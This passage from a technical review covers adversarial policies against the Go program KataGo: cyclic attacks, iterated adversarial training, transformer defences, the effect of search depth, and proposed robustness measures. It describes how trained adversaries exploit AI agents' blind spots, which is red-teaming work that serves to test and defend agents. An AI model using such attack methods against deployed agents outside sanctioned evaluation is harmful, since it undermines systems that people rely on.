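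They also found an attack that did not involve rings, in which an adversary that won 91% of games at 512 visits got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and this rule then stopped KataGo from recapturing. When the developer added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training, the attacks' win rates fell to 3% at 4,096 visits and 0% at 512. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which captured larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits against the patched network of May 2024. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month.

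For the second defence, iterated adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general strength. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat every adversary it had met so far.

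They then trained a new adversary against the final version of KataGo, starting from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary never saw the intermediate versions of KataGo. It also found a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with under 5% of the compute used to train the victim. The adversaries in the nine rounds had all captured rings, varying mostly in the size and shape of the group inside. A person who can stop one of these attacks can stop them all, but KataGo had to learn to stop each variation almost separately.

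The defended program also played worse Go. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended network that the nine rounds started from won 66% of games against the final version. This resembles the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers, although Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because good play and robust play do not conflict there in principle.

The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, might learn a local test for whether a group is safe and fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore chose a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it entirely by self-play. It reached about the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained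 against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got better results on a narrower test with a network that interleaves convolutional and transformer layers. In 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained rings, their network lost 23.91% of games to the original cyclic adversary, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. They trained no new adversary against it, so the result shows only that the network is less vulnerable to an old attack, as the patched KataGo networks were before someone adapted the attack to them.

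With the type of network largely ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. An opponent of identical strength and habits rarely sets up a ring, so the program gets little practice at defending one. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes a more general problem. In simple self-play, learning often cycles instead of settling at an equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player could improve on alone. Fictitious play, in which each new policy is the best response to the average of all earlier ones, is guaranteed to converge. But every iteration requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and the guarantee assumes accurate best responses, which nobody can compute for Go.

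### What search does and does not repair

Extra search makes KataGo harder to exploit. The original cyclic adversary's win rate against the undefended program fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so search alone is not a practical defence.

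Search can correct a mistake if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. In a cyclic attack, the network misevaluates the ring until just before the capture, so a search that stops earlier mostly adds more wrong estimates. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately with more visits.

Some attacks become much weaker when the victim searches more deeply. The fresh adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the ninth adversary from the iterated training, which had also trained only against victims with up to 512 visits, still won 42% at 65,536. An evaluator cannot predict from results at low visit counts which attacks will still work at higher ones. Evaluators should therefore test at the search budget the agent will use, as well as above and below it.

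Search also doesn't remove the errors in the network itself. During the iterated training, every version of KataGo remained easy to beat when it used very few search visits per move, even if it reliably beat the same adversary when it used more. An agent that has to act quickly would have only the weaker protection of a small search.

### Scoring robustness without a norm ball

An opponent in Go may make any legal move, so there is no budget $\varepsilon$ to report. Game theory has a standard measure, exploitability. If $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the average payoff to an opponent $\pi'$ against the agent $\pi$, and $v$ is the payoff to that opponent when both sides play perfectly, then

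$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',\pi)-v.$$

A trained opponent's average winnings give a lower bound on the most any opponent could win against the agent, just as any attack on a classifier gives an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), opponents trained to exploit a Liar's Poker agent won about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against versions with much more training. The agent probably became harder to exploit, but the results could be the same if its weaknesses had only become harder to find.

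Exploitability is also of limited use in Go, where even the best agents lose nearly every game to some opponent. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three other measures.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For an agent $\pi$ and a set $\mathcal T$ of possible ways to train an adversary,

$$C_p(\pi)=\min_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\big\{\mathrm{compute}(\tau):\ \text{the adversary from }\tau\text{ beats }\pi\text{ in at least }1-p\text{ of games}\big\},$$

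where the adversary may use no more computation per move than the agent. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on $C_p$, because a cheaper one may exist. Even without an exploit, $C_{0.5}$ cannot exceed the cost of training $\pi$, since an attacker could repeat that training and win half the games against the result. If the attacker can copy the parameters, $C_{0.5}$ is zero, so the measure means little for agents whose parameters are public.

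Researchers often report an adversary's training compute as a share of its victim's, so the figure also depends on an uncertain estimate of the victim's compute. Wang and colleagues put the cyclic adversary at 14% of KataGo's compute, while Tseng and colleagues put the same adversary at 10% because they estimated that KataGo's training used more compute.

Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly an agent's win rate against an adversary rises as the agent searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues had each victim play a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search. A victim fails the test if it needs more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy. Every defended program failed against its strongest adversary, though the programs did well against some weaker ones.

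Human robustness concerns blunders that people would avoid. Suppose an observer who knows how the game will go picks moments for a person of ordinary skill to take over from the agent. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better than the agent, the agent is not human-robust. Every defended Go program failed this test, since an amateur can avoid the fatal mistakes practically every time. The test requires no compute estimates and corresponds to the requirement that an adversarial example should not fool a person. But somebody has to judge what an ordinary player would have done, and an agent could pass while losing to strategies too deep for people to understand.

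### Whether the defences raised the attacker's cost

The table gives the main results for cyclic attacks. The compute column shows the total compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim. All the figures use estimates from Tseng and colleagues.

| Victim | Adversary's compute | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
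|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo | 10% | 97% | 72% at ten million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds, ninth adversary | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds, fresh adversary | 5% | 4% | not reported |
| Vision transformer | 467% | not reported | 78% |

The vision transformer's figure is so high because the model had little training and its adversary's total includes all the compute used to train the original cyclic adversary. Fine-tuning alone took about 73% as much compute as training the victim.

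The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that tricked KataGo into passing took 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day of work for one processor). Once the hard-coded rule was in place, an adversary needed 164 GPU-days to start beating KataGo without search, and 2,223 to become the full cyclic adversary. After another 1,155 GPU-days of fine-tuning against the patched KataGo of May 2023, it won only 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues concluded that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require too much compute. The best evidence for this is the fresh adversary in the table, whose progress stalled at high search after 1,401 GPU-days. Each fixed attack also took little compute to stop. Over the nine rounds, training took 282 GPU-days for the defender and 5,114 for the adversaries.

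The compute needed for a successful attack did not rise steadily, though. The adversary that beat KataGo's May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of training beyond an earlier one, and its win rate was still rising when Tseng and colleagues stopped. The fresh adversary also learned to beat the nine-round program at 256 visits sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days to KataGo's training, including the practice attacks, which is nearly five times the compute used to train the fresh adversary.

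A stalled attack also does not prove that a better one would take a lot of compute. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. The safest reading is that the defences increased the compute needed to train an attack that wins reliably against deep search, but attacks that beat shallow search still needed little compute. The defences also did not stop people from copying an attack once it was known, and an expert player reproduced several of the later ones by hand.

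### Games that are not two-sided contests

Training an adversary to minimise the victim's reward makes sense when one player's loss is the other's gain. In a game that rewards cooperation, the adversary can do this just by not cooperating. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested this in a coin-collecting game. The ordinary adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored zero and the test gave no information about any of them.

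The remedy was to limit the adversary to strategies that would be sensible for a player trying to score. The restricted adversary moved around the board in the opposite direction from the convention the victim had learned. The victim earned 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with this partner. It could not adapt to an equally reasonable convention, which matters even if nobody is attacking.

The number of players also matters. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents that belonged to neither side to make a victim lose, and its tests included maps from the strategy game StarCraft II. PATROL, an existing defence, worked only in zero-sum games with one victim and one adversary, and only if the defender already knew about the attacker's agent.

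An evaluator can also look for weaknesses without training an opponent. MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches directly for game situations that a policy handles badly. It needs no gradients and works with any type of agent, so it takes much less compute than training a Go adversary. But a bad situation only becomes an attack if an opponent can steer the game into it, and the cyclic adversary spent most of its training learning to do that.
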